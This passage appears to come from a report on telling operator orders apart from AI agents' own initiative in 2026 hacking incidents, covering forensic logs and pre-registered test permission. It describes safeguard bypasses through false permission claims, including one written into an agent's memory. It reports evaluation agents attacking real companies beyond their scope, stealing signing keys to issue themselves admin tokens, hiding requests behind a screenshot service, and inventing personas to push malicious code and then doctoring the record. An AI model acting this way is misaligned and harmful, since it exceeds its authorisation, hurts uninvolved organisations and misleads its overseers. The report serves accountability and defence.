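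The sessions also show how the operators and the agent divided the work. The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026) notes that the operators gave the agent credentials or an existing route into a network before it began exploiting anything, which rules out the possibility that the agent entered these companies on its own.

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, covers a wider range of people. It draws on prompt logs and related files collected from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Claiming to have ownership or permission, or to be taking part in a hacking contest, was among the most common ways of getting past safeguards. One fraudster, probably Russian-speaking, wrote such a claim into the agent's persistent memory so that it applied to every later session. The same collection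 of files described the fraudster's main project, a chatbot for cheating people out of cryptocurrency.

In another case, a Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag exercise. Over two very long sessions, the agent performed more than 4,200 tool actions, some of them against live surveillance-camera services whose streams the operator wanted to watch without an account. The prompts included the capture-the-flag claim, but they also named the targets, which were real services with real cameras.

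Talos also found a workspace that looked legitimate. Its owner was working on a private bug bounty program at Bugcrowd, a company through which businesses pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The instruction file listed the permitted hosts, the forbidden domains, the excluded kinds of flaw and the payment for each grade of finding. It also restricted the agent to testing without logging in. The agent had produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft submission.

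A criminal could also write such a file, so it can't prove that the permission existed. That is why some people want a signed record from before the test. The file is still better evidence than a bare claim, because it contains details an investigator can check with Bugcrowd and because the later work matches it.

Talos could not tell from some logs whether the work was authorized. One operator, who spoke Brazilian Portuguese, had 64 sessions that included work on a staging system, test spreadsheets and a report attributed to a security company, all of which suggested genuine consulting. But the operator also had the agent try about 1.9 million passwords in one run, and tested passwords against a shared-hosting address after acknowledging that it did not belong to the target. The operator may have been a real consultant who exceeded a contract, or may have had no contract for some of the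 work. The sessions show what the operator ordered but contain very little evidence of what the sites' owners had agreed to.

OALABS analysts doubted that even people can reliably tell red-team work from hacking, and said the only difference is often who pays for the report. But their case was easier to judge because the intruder asked how to profit from the data. If he had stopped after each break-in report, the prompts alone would have been much weaker evidence of hacking.

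Operators also posed as testers in the Claude Code espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, after detecting suspicious activity in mid-September. Anthropic said the attackers had succeeded against a small number of their targets, and it had high confidence that they were Chinese and state-sponsored. Outsiders complained that it had published too little for them to check its claims. The complaint is fair with regard to the attribution, since readers had to trust Anthropic's reading of its own records. In the OALABS and Aur0ra cases, by contrast, people with no stake in the model had obtained the sessions independently.

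These cases probably make session records look more useful than they usually are. Talos got its material because the operators had accidentally exposed it online, one of its researchers told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026). The OALABS intruder left his files on somebody else's server. The sample does not include careful operators, who are also the most likely to keep a false story consistent to the end.

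### Human orders that look like autonomy

People can also make the opposite mistake and think an agent acted on its own initiative when a person told it what to do. An operator may encourage this mistake to avoid blame, or because an agent that seems to act on its own attracts more attention than one following orders.

In February 2026 an agent published a blog post attacking a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Until its operator came forward, readers could not tell whether a person had ordered the post, had given the agent a quarrelsome persona, or had merely left it running. The operator's admission established that there was a responsible person, but an operator has a stake in how much direction he or she reports giving. The records that could test the operator's account are the messages sent to the agent before the post went up, the history of its persona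 file, and any later changes to either.

Outsiders without those records can sometimes get a hint from timing. Researchers have examined the intervals between posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to distinguish agents acting on a timer from those that people were prompting. An agent that wakes on a fixed schedule tends to post at regular intervals, and a person who steps in disturbs the rhythm. A simple measure of irregularity is the coefficient of variation:

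coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

Two invented accounts each post every 30 minutes on average. The first has intervals of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, so its coefficient of variation is about 0.02. The second has intervals of 2, 3, 90 and 25 minutes, so its coefficient is about 1.2. The first pattern looks like a timer, while the second looks like a person stepping in whenever they choose.

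The method detects when people intervene, which is only part of the question. A person can write an inflammatory post and leave it for the agent to publish on schedule, and the timing will look automatic. An agent that replies whenever others write to it may look irregular even when its operator isn't intervening. Four intervals are also far too few to judge a real account. Timing is a reasonable way to choose which accounts to examine more closely, but the prompts are much better evidence of who decided what to say.

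### What developers and deployers would have to keep

All of this requires that someone kept the records. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers (the companies that put an agent into service) keep three kinds of information and give it to investigators on request.

Activity logs would record the inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component of the agent, including system prompts, user prompts, outside text such as web pages, reasoning and actions. Each entry would include a timestamp, anonymized identifiers for the user and session, and the identity of the component. Unless the components are logged separately, a fault in the harness can look like a decision by the model.

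The second kind is documentation of the system, including a log of changes to the model's training and to the harness. The third covers what the agent tried to do with each tool, what came back, what errors occurred and what state the tool was in before and after. Ezell and colleagues would also record how the agent gained access to a tool, whether through the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account the agent created for itself. This may be the most useful item for working out who gave the orders, because it could show whether the operator gave the agent a password or the agent found it in somebody else's files.

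An incident report would contain much less than the retained files. It would give the exact model and system version, nonsensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted version of the relevant logs. Prompts often contain personal information, so only investigators who needed the full logs would receive them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period, and for longer when an incident needs investigation or when the agent is put to riskier uses, such as financial decisions. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies.

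The proposal fits a company that runs agents for its customers better than it fits OpenClaw. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is the deployer, so the duty to preserve the evidence would fall on the most likely suspect. By default, OpenClaw also deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when it starts up. The two companies compared their findings seven days after the last recorded action in the Hugging Face attack, and logs kept under that default could easily have been gone by then. The vendor that served the model would have its own copy of the calls, unless the customer had a no-storage agreement or the operator ran the model on their own hardware.

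### Missing, mixed and doctored records

When a user deletes an OpenClaw session, the program removes it from the index and adds the deletion time to the transcript's filename, but leaves the contents on the disk. Other software keeps far less. Gruber and Hilgert compared their findings with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for running several agents together, in which investigators recovered no structured record of tool calls. Those investigators did not look for reasoning traces, so some of the difference between the findings may come from the search rather than the software.

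Partial records can be useful and still leave the agent's role unclear. Talos recovered no conversations from a French-speaking operator whose tools had harvested credentials from 54 targets, but it did recover the operator's standing instructions and a list of 121 command patterns that the agent could run without asking. Those files show that a person had set up the harvesting and agreed in advance to the kinds of command involved. Talos did have conversations from a separate operation that mined cryptocurrency on hijacked machines. They showed that the operator used AI to manage servers, but nothing in them connected the AI to the mining tools, so the agent's presence on the operator's computer does not establish that it took part in the mining.

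A session record can also combine the activity of two people. The Claude installation in the OALABS case had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design. An intruder broke into the developer's machine on February 2, 2026, and copied the entire installation to another server two weeks later. The agent's record therefore contained both the developer's harmless sessions and the intruder's criminal ones. An investigator who attributed the whole history to the installation's owner would have blamed the developer for the intruder's crimes. OALABS avoided this error by putting the sessions in chronological order, which showed that the user had changed.

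Deliberate changes are harder to deal with. OpenClaw stores transcripts as ordinary text files, which an operator with disk access can edit. Deleting an instruction could make an ordered attack look like the model's own initiative, and adding one could do the reverse. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in the runtime logs but not in the transcript. This check can catch someone who has removed an action, but it is less useful if they have only rewritten a prompt, and it can't be done if the runtime logs are gone.

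Investigators can address this by comparing the transcript with records the operator would find harder to change, such as the chat service's copy of a message. The open-source forensic tool agentdfir can check a transcript against the operating system's logs. It can also trace who wrote each line of an instruction file and whether the line came from a tool result, which helps identify planted instructions. Agents may interfere with the record too. Redwood Research reports that agents in the Hugging Face case prototyped ways to run a different command from the one they appeared to run.

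### When the instruction is a standing one

Even a complete and honest record may not settle whether the model acted on its own initiative, because operators often give an agent a role or a general method and let it work out the rest. In August 2025 Anthropic described an extortionist who had written preferred hacking methods into Claude Code's standing instructions file. The file was only a guide, and Claude Code still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the extortion demands to frighten each victim.

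Those decisions do not amount to the model's own initiative, because the operator had ordered extortion and somebody had to choose the data and write the demands. Responsibility for a crime does not shift to the agent just because it chose the means. A record of the operator's request is enough to establish misuse here, even if the agent made nearly all the tactical choices.

The difficulty grows as the instruction becomes more general. One Spanish-speaking operator in Talos's collection built an OpenClaw agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and its own memory, methods and standing instructions. After working out a testing method with an uncensored model, the operator switched the agent to an autonomous mode to work through a list of apps. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users, and prepared a withdrawal of funds. The agent's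 diary also described changing the name of a victim's bot to a defacement label and watching how its payment channel responded.

The theft fits the operator's evident purpose. The defacement is harder to attribute, since it earned nothing and could have alerted the victim. If a prompt asked for it, the operator directed it. Without such a prompt, one examiner could reasonably say that anyone who creates a criminal hacker has asked for vandalism, and another that the operator wanted only money and the agent added the vandalism itself. The reasoning recorded just before the act might help, but for many models that record is only a summary from the vendor, and the reasoning often omits what influenced the model. Under Gruber and Hilgert's scheme, the defacement would be classed as either derived from an ambiguous instruction or indeterminate, depending on how much of the conversation survived.

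## The view that permission must be recorded before the test

Talos could read what the Brazilian operator typed but could not tell whether the sites' owners had hired a tester. Any agreement from the owners would be in a contract or an email that the agent had no reason to handle. Supporters of this view conclude that permission needs a separate record, made before the test by whoever has the right to give it.

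The argument for recording permission before a test is that an approval written afterward proves little. Once an attack is discovered, an honest tester and a thief both want an approval to show, and either could quickly write one. Before the attack, the tester loses little by leaving a signed list of targets with someone who will keep it, but for the thief the same list would be close to a confession. Professionals who test security by breaking into buildings and networks have long recorded permission in advance, because without the owner's permission their work is a crime.

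### What human testers put in writing

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published for US federal agencies, describes the usual documents for a security test. The main one is the rules of engagement, which set the limits of the test and authorize acts that the organization's policies normally prohibit, such as attacks that compromise a system. The rules name the testers and specify the permitted hours, locations and tools. They also list the systems open to attack, by IP address where that makes sense, and include an "exclude list" of systems to leave alone, such as a payroll database. The leader of the test team and one of the organization's senior managers both sign the rules. A tester who wants to depart from them needs permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed them.

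If someone else owns part of the network, that owner usually has to consent in writing too. This matters even more for agents than for human testers, because an agent may escape from its sandbox onto other people's machines.

For physical tests, the guide recommends an authorization letter, a form with signatures and contact details that testers can show to guards or police. The letter has to be short, because it must convince someone who knows nothing about the test and has to decide within minutes.

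The testers also keep an activity log, with the time, tool, commands and source address of every test. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a script that captures each keystroke, partly so that testers can answer accusations that they caused damage. They also want every tester to have a separate administrator account, which the organization can monitor and then close. An investigator can compare the log with the rules of engagement to find where a tester exceeded them.

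Deconfliction is the procedure by which defenders who notice an attack find out whether it is a drill. If every defender could ask, the drill would no longer test how they respond to a real attack. Under *How the Red Team Operates*, a handbook page from the software company GitLab, the red team neither confirms nor denies that suspicious activity is its own. Only designated staff can get an answer, in private chat channels, and their job includes stopping a drill before it affects production systems or escalates to outsiders. Everyone else must treat the activity as potentially malicious.

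The US military does much the same with people it calls trusted agents. The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. They need authorization to reveal targets, addresses or when an operation starts and ends. When a red team assesses a live network, only the trusted agents know what the team is doing.

A contact who answers "yes, that's us" confirms that a drill is under way and that the activity is part of it, but not that the activity is within the rules. Other activity on the same network may also be hostile. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a real intruder may happen to attack during a test, and that testers may cause an incident themselves. In either case, they advise the testers to stop work on the affected systems while the organization responds.

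### The courthouse in Iowa

After midnight on September 11, 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn broke into the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa. They worked for Coalfire Labs, a security company that Iowa's state court administration had hired to test its buildings and networks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020), the contract allowed them to impersonate staff and enter restricted areas but not to force doors open or try to subvert alarms. They set off an alarm, waited for the police as procedure required, and gave the deputies a letter that described the job and listed state employees who could vouch for them.

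The deputies phoned some of those employees and seemed satisfied. According to *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026), the officers told the pair they were free to go. Then Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived and took them to jail.

Leonard had reasons for doubting the letter. One of the listed contacts did not answer the phone, and another did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The testers had opened the front door by slipping a plastic cutting board through a crack and working the lock, which Leonard regarded as forcing the door. He also accused them of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denied. Reason's *Brickbat* (2026) reports that, above all, he insisted that he controlled the courthouse and that nobody else could authorize such work.

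That last claim had some basis. The courts hired a law firm to investigate, and it found that the contract was ambiguous about physical tests after business hours (Associated Press, 2019). It also found that the courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversaw inside county courthouses, but that it was unclear whether this extended beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, admitted that the company had not known how ownership was divided between state and county. The testers said that a trooper had come across them at the state courts' own building, verified their authorization and let them carry on.

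The letter soon convinced the first officers on the scene that they were not dealing with thieves. But even a genuine signature could not give the state courts authority over entry to a county building, and the contract was too vague to settle the arguments about methods and hours.

The record also has to reach the people making decisions. DeMercurio and Wynn say the sheriff did not tell the magistrate at their first hearing that the state had hired them. They say the magistrate later attested that she would probably have released them had she known. The two spent nearly 24 hours in custody before being released on $100,000 bail. Prosecutors reduced the felony burglary charges to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020.

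The two men sued the county and Leonard. Their lawyer, Diaz (2026), reports in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* that they agreed on January 21, 2026, to drop the suit in return for $600,000. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorized, but it is not a ruling on who may permit a break-in at a county courthouse. The testers had gone to jail for what may have been a mistake by their client, the state courts, which had given the disputed permission. Diaz complains that the courts distanced themselves from the two men and were immune from being sued.

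McAndrew said that when a client's security chief asked Coalfire to test certain IP addresses, the company typically accepted the request as sufficient. A developer that sends an agent against an address range takes the same risk that Coalfire took with the building, because the range may include machines belonging to a cloud provider's other customers.

### The alarm over Democratic voter data

In August 2018 two companies warned the Democratic National Committee (DNC) about a website that imitated the login page of VoteBuilder, the committee's voter database. Russian hackers had broken into the committee's computers two years earlier, and its staff thought the page was a nearly complete attempt to steal passwords. The hosting company suspended the site's account, and the DNC contacted federal law enforcement.

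The account belonged to a contractor working for the Michigan Democratic Party. *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test* (Barrow, 2018) quotes Bob Lord, the DNC's security chief, as saying, "This was an unauthorized test, not an attack." According to CyberScoop, the Michigan chairman said his organization had approved the simulation, while Lord said neither the DNC, VoteBuilder nor any of the committee's vendors had authorized it.

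Both men could be right. The DNC gives state parties access to parts of the database, so the Michigan party had an obvious interest in whether its own people would fall for a fake login page. But the Michigan party did not run the database and could not approve an imitation of it on the DNC's behalf.

Even if the Michigan party had a written approval in its files, it didn't help that week, because the people who found the page had no reason to look in Michigan. Lord said that anyone running a phishing test should notify the other parties concerned. One phone call to the DNC beforehand could have prevented the alarm. The DNC still acted correctly on what it knew. The false alarm caused it some embarrassment, but it could have lost the voter file if it had dismissed a real attack as a drill.

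### Identifying agents and the people behind them

A deputy could check DeMercurio's and Wynn's names against a letter, but an agent run has no identity unless somebody gives it one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual instances of an AI system, such as a single chat session, with attached information about whom an investigator should contact. Such an identifier connects an action to a run but does not show that anybody permitted the action.

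Signed delegation adds a record of the permission. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South and colleagues (2025) propose extending the protocols that let people log in to one service with an account from another. A named person would sign a digital statement that a particular agent may do certain things on their behalf. For example, an evaluation manager could sign a statement that run 212 may attack two test machines until 6 p.m. Each machine would check the signature, run number and time before accepting a connection. If the agent passed part of the job to a subagent, it could pass on some or all of its permission, but no more.

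Agents could also sign their web requests. The operator publishes one of a pair of cryptographic keys and signs each request with the other, so the receiving site can verify who sent it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, published a standard for such signatures in 2024, and NIST began work on agent identity and authorization in early 2026.

OpenAI says its network controls were partly a response to the risk of being unable to attribute a model's actions on the network. Yet by design, many runs logged in to its Artifactory server with the same credential. A log entry under a shared credential is equally likely whichever of the runs made it, so it has a likelihood ratio of one between any two of them and doesn't help investigators tell them apart.

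Investigators can use network addresses and transcripts to narrow down the source of an action, and OpenAI's staff traced the scanning of June 27 to an ExploitGym run. The shared login also made it harder to enforce limits. A training run that fills in a spreadsheet and a test run that attacks software need different permissions, and a single credential can't limit each run to the permissions it needs. Agents used the login's access to build their first message board, without exploiting any vulnerability. In late June an agent used the same credential as the first step toward administrator access. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in early July.

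Separate identities would not have been enough, because agents can steal keys. On July 19, agents running another internal OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of Artifactory's cache, decrypted a signing key, and used it to issue themselves a new administrator token, which the server accepted. A valid signature proves only that somebody had the key, so an approver's key has to be stored where no agent can reach it.

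An agent's requests can also go unsigned if it sends them through another service. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent sent some requests through a public screenshot service. It put a small program inside a long web address, the service's browser opened the address and ran the program, and the agent read the results from the screenshot. A site contacted this way would have seen the screenshot service's browser and no signature from OpenAI. Signatures therefore identify agents that stay on the route their operator set up. An agent that has found another way out may well leave no signature, so an unsigned request does not rule out any company's involvement.

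### A test record, worked through

The documents that human testers use can be adapted for agents. In this invented example, a developer called Northfield plans to test a new model's hacking skill on machines rented from a company that runs practice networks.

| Field | Northfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Runs covered | Evaluation 31, runs 1 to 400 |
| Approver | The head of evaluations, by name, with her signature |
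| Owner's consent | Signature of the practice network's owner |
| Model version | Checkpoint 88, with a hash of its weights |
| Harness | Hash of the software that runs the agent |
| Targets | Twelve machines, listed by address |
| Exclusions | Every other system, including the public internet |
| Permitted methods | Exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords |
| Time window | March 3, 08:00, to March 5, 20:00 UTC |
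| Contact | A phone number that somebody answers day and night |

Northfield does not want competitors to read this in advance. It therefore adds a long random number, *r*, to the record and computes a hash of the two together:

published hash = H(record, *r*)

On March 2, Northfield sends the hash to an outside registry, which publishes it with the date and time. Northfield keeps the record and *r* private.

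The random number stops a competitor from guessing the record behind a hash. If a competitor could narrow the entries to 50 possible models, 1,000 sets of targets and 200 time windows, there would be ten million possible records, and an ordinary computer could quickly hash them all and look for a match. Adding 256 random bits would make that search infeasible.

On March 4 an agent breaks into an online bookshop. The bookshop traces the attack to Northfield, which replies that it was running a test and hands over the record and *r*. The bookshop's investigator computes the hash, finds that it matches the published one, confirms that the registry received it before the runs began, and checks both signatures. Northfield was telling the truth about the test, but the same record is the best evidence that nobody permitted the break-in, because the bookshop is not among the twelve machines and the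 record excludes the public internet.

Northfield could not have written this approval after hearing from the bookshop, because a new record would not have matched the published hash. For the same reason, it could not add the bookshop to the targets, extend the time window or replace the approver's name with a junior employee's. If it gave investigators a different harness from the one it had declared, the harness hash would not match. Showing that the declared model and harness actually ran also requires attestation.

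### Lies that a record does not prevent

An operator can approve too much. If Northfield had entered "all systems" and "all methods" for the whole year, the hash would still have matched, but the record would have been almost worthless. Broad approvals are used in practice. GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, in a 2024 version, puts every system that GitLab manages in scope and requires no prior approval for any activity that meets the written rules. This is reasonable for a company testing its own property, and the rules include the caveat that third-party systems often need their owners' permission. But such an approval is weak evidence about a particular intrusion at GitLab, since it would cover a planned exercise and a rogue employee's first steps equally well.

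An operator can also file an approval for every run, including criminal ones, and disclose it only when caught. In the earlier example, where 80% of real tests had a signed record, the likelihood ratio was 160. If abusers began filing records for 10% of their sessions, the ratio would fall to 8 (0.80 / 0.10), and if they filed them as often as real testers, it would fall to 1. Requiring a precise list of targets limits this tactic, because a thief must either name the real company and get or forge its signature, or name only a practice network and have a valid record that doesn't cover the theft.

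Selective disclosure is harder to spot. An operator might file twenty records with different targets and later reveal only the one that fits what the agent did, or file one strict record and claim to have lost it after the agent breaks its terms. The registry can make both difficult by numbering each operator's records, tying each record to particular runs and keeping a sealed copy of its contents. An investigator can then demand every record for the period.

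Hashing a permission record does not give whoever issued it the authority to grant that permission. Leonard would have raised the same objection even if the Iowa courts had lodged their letter with a strict registry. The Northfield record therefore has a line for the owner's signature. Authority is simpler to establish in bug bounty programs, such as the Bugcrowd one that Talos found an agent working on, because the business that wants its systems tested sets the scope itself. An investigator can ask the business or the platform for the terms in force on the day, which testers cannot alter.

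### Cost, secrecy and a model that knows it is in a test

Developers run some hacking evaluations thousands of times. If a manager had to sign a record for each run, the manager would soon be signing without reading, and the signature would no longer show that anybody had considered the targets. It would be more sensible for the manager to sign once for each evaluation and for the harness to attach run numbers automatically. The manager would sign again only if the model, the harness or the targets changed.

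Recording permission before a test seems to add little work to the other precautions that developers now ask for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists practices for outside organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Before every evaluation, they should verify that the sandbox is closed, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that each challenge can be solved. Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and a monitor with the same information should end any run that violates them. Testers who do all this have already written most of a test record. The listed practices do not require anyone to sign the scope or lodge it with an outsider, steps that would let a victim check it later.

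The burden would be heavier for small testers. If nearly every large developer lodged records, a missing record would become strong evidence of misuse. If 99% of real tests and 0.5% of misuse sessions had a record, a missing record would be about 100 times as likely in a misuse session as in a real test (0.995 / 0.01). A self-employed consultant who had a genuine contract but didn't know the registry existed would then look like a criminal. Any such rule would need a free, simple registry, and investigators would still have to ask the client whether the test was authorised.

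Companies also have good reasons to keep tests secret. A test's details may reveal an unreleased model or a weakness in a customer's network, and defenders who know the date of a drill will behave differently. Publishing only a hash avoids most of these problems. An organization can also give full details to a few people without warning everyone else, as the military does with its trusted agents.

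A hash doesn't help a victim in the middle of an attack. In July Hugging Face had nobody to ask. If there had been a registry with sealed copies, Hugging Face's staff could have asked whether any approved test targeted the company. The answer would have been no, and they would rightly have kept treating the intrusion as an attack. It would have been more useful to ask about the source. Scarfone and colleagues recommend listing the addresses from which testers will work, so that administrators can distinguish a test from a malicious attack. If OpenAI had registered its Artifactory hostname this way, Hugging Face could have looked up the owner as soon as it found the name in its evidence, instead of waiting for OpenAI to make the connection. The registry would have to verify who was asking, or intruders could use it to learn which attacks were drills.

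The remaining objection is that a model may find the record, realize that it is in a test and behave better or worse than it otherwise would. This could spoil a test of what a model does when it believes the stakes are real. It matters less in a test of hacking skill, because the prompt usually already presents the task as an exercise.

Developers can mostly avoid this by keeping the record out of the agent's reach. The approver signs it on a separate system, the registry holds the hash, and a gateway outside the sandbox adds any signature to the agent's web requests. If ordinary runs carry identifiers of the same form, an agent that finds its identifier can't tell from it whether it is in a test. A developer can also leave the scope out of the prompt, but then investigators can't use the record to show that the agent disobeyed an instruction, because nobody told the agent its limits.

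## Whether permission for a test covers what the agent did in it

The fictional bookshop break-in was easy to judge because Northfield had limited the test to twelve listed machines. Few of the real tests that went wrong in 2026 had such a list. Developers approved them, switched off the usual filters and told the agents to hack something, often without saying where the hacking had to stop. When agents then broke into real companies, people who agreed on most of the facts disagreed about whether the harm came from the test or from the model.

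People who blame the test point to its designers' choices. The designers ran a hacking agent without the filters that stop customers from misusing the same model. They gave it a hard target, counted only a captured flag as success and, in several cases, told it falsely that it could not reach the internet. They argue that an agent that attacks whatever it finds under those conditions is following orders in an environment its designers failed to isolate, and that attributing the attacks to the model's own initiative would excuse careless engineering.

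People who blame the model argue that the act itself was unauthorized, since nobody at the developer wanted a real company hacked and no owner agreed to it. In their view, a gap in the test's restrictions did not amount to permission. A person who joined a hacking exercise and ended up inside an uninvolved company's customer database should stop, and developers train their models to do the same.

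If the fault is in the test, the developer can repair the sandbox, rewrite the prompt and release the model, but a fault in the model may also affect customers.

### Four incidents in one contractor's environment

Anthropic's four incidents are the hardest to judge because the instructions gave so little detail. All four took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that creates hacking evaluations for AI developers. Every prompt stated that there was no internet access, which was false because of the misconfiguration. According to Anthropic's September assessment, none of the prompts listed the systems in scope or limited where the model could look for the flag. In each run, one copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human involvement. The hacking filters were off, but the models in the first three incidents to come to light had their ordinary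 safety training.

The fourth incident to come to light was one of the oldest. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave its target machine a network address that clashed with another machine's. This cut off the target and made the task impossible. The model recognized this and tried to quit, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the model's harness. It tried to quit seven more times. It also looked for other routes to the target, found the open connection and entered a machine belonging to a third party. A file there contained a password that gave it administrator access. The model collected more credentials, changed settings to make the machine easier to enter, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process.

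In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it attacked the intended target for about 1,800 actions without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data, deleted an account and copied chat histories. The attack ended when the business's server stopped responding. The model attacked the same business in all four runs of the exercise, and in none of them did it recognize that the business was real and stop. Anthropic reported in July that in two of the runs, the model reasoned that the business must be part of the exercise.

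Claude Mythos 5 read a document in its fictional company's files telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Anthropic is unsure whether this was the exercise's intended solution but considers it plausible, and it would have hurt nobody in a sealed environment with a fake PyPI. To publish on the real PyPI, the model needed an email address, and it looked for a phone number to get one. It tried to use credentials for payment companies and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number, then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies scanning new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's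 live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when the session timed out.

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the target down after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 other machines and mistook its target's neighbors on the network for other contestants' targets. It broke into one, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped. It was the only one of the four models to stop an attack because the target was real.

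In July Anthropic gave reasons to blame the setup. A capture-the-flag prompt is an instruction to attack another system, so attacking one was in line with the task. Practice ranges also contain realistic detail, so such detail is not clear evidence that a target is real. The company thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly listed what was in and out of scope.

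This argument is strongest for the Opus 4.6 version, which tried to leave eight times and could not. It is weakest for Opus 4.7, which wrote that it was looking at a real website with real users. Mythos 5 falls between the two, since its package may have been the right answer to the exercise, but Anthropic concluded in September that other steps in its plan, such as the search for cryptocurrency, were unlikely to be part of any capture-the-flag task.

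The false statement that there was no internet access also implied that nothing on the internet belonged to the exercise, so reaching the internet was evidence that something was wrong. A human contractor would have phoned the client, but the designers had given the models nobody to contact. When Anthropic later re-ran the research model with a working command for giving up, the model used it every time within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.7 mostly left the real site alone once researchers added a notice that access was not permitted. A few sentences in the prompts might have prevented much of the damage.

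### Similar cases at Meta and Google

Meta disclosed on August 5, 2026, that one of its models had broken into another organization's systems during a test. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that a mistake by Irregular "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet during evaluation". *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, cites The Information's report that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered the victim's internal environment. Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that it did not involve a sandbox escape.

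Each company's statement suits its own interests. Meta attributes the mistake to its contractor, and Irregular plays down what the model did. The open connection explains how Muse Spark reached the victim, but judging whether the model should have known better would require the prompt and the transcript.

The US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive with concerns that included the company's "governance for authorizing reduced safety guardrails during model evaluation". Somebody had to decide that a hacking agent could run without its filters, and that decision is easier to trace to a person than anything the agent did later.

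Google's case was the last to come out, in September, when the company confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini models had entered three companies' servers in May during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. Until then, Google had been one of the only AI labs without such a disclosure, according to Sabin (2026) in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Menon, in *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, writes that the models got in by guessing passwords and using leaked logins. They reportedly retrieved no information. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, sees human error in the details. That is a fair description of the open connection, but Gemini guessed the passwords itself.

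Models from three rival developers attacked real companies during tests run by the same contractor. This suggests that the test setup contributed to the attacks, since the contractor is the obvious common factor. But the evidence is limited because developers disclose break-ins and have no reason to announce runs in which a model found an open connection and left it alone. Without a count of those runs, we can't tell how often an open connection alone leads a model to attack.

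### A test with the internet open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published such a count for one of its own evaluations. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a hacking challenge in simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour.

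In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

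The institute had approved internet access without saying what the agents could do with it. According to Out-Law, a legal news service run by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute's technical report acknowledges that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". The institute explains that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to believe the challenge could not be solved within its scope.

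Those faults in the test do not explain the differences between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

All seven models had the same open internet access and lacked the same filters. If the setup alone had caused the misbehavior, it should have been spread more evenly across the models. Some agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt contained everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

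The comparison is only suggestive. Most of the actions belonged to one long line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent. Some models may also have received more of the faulty prompts than others. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were acting on real people.

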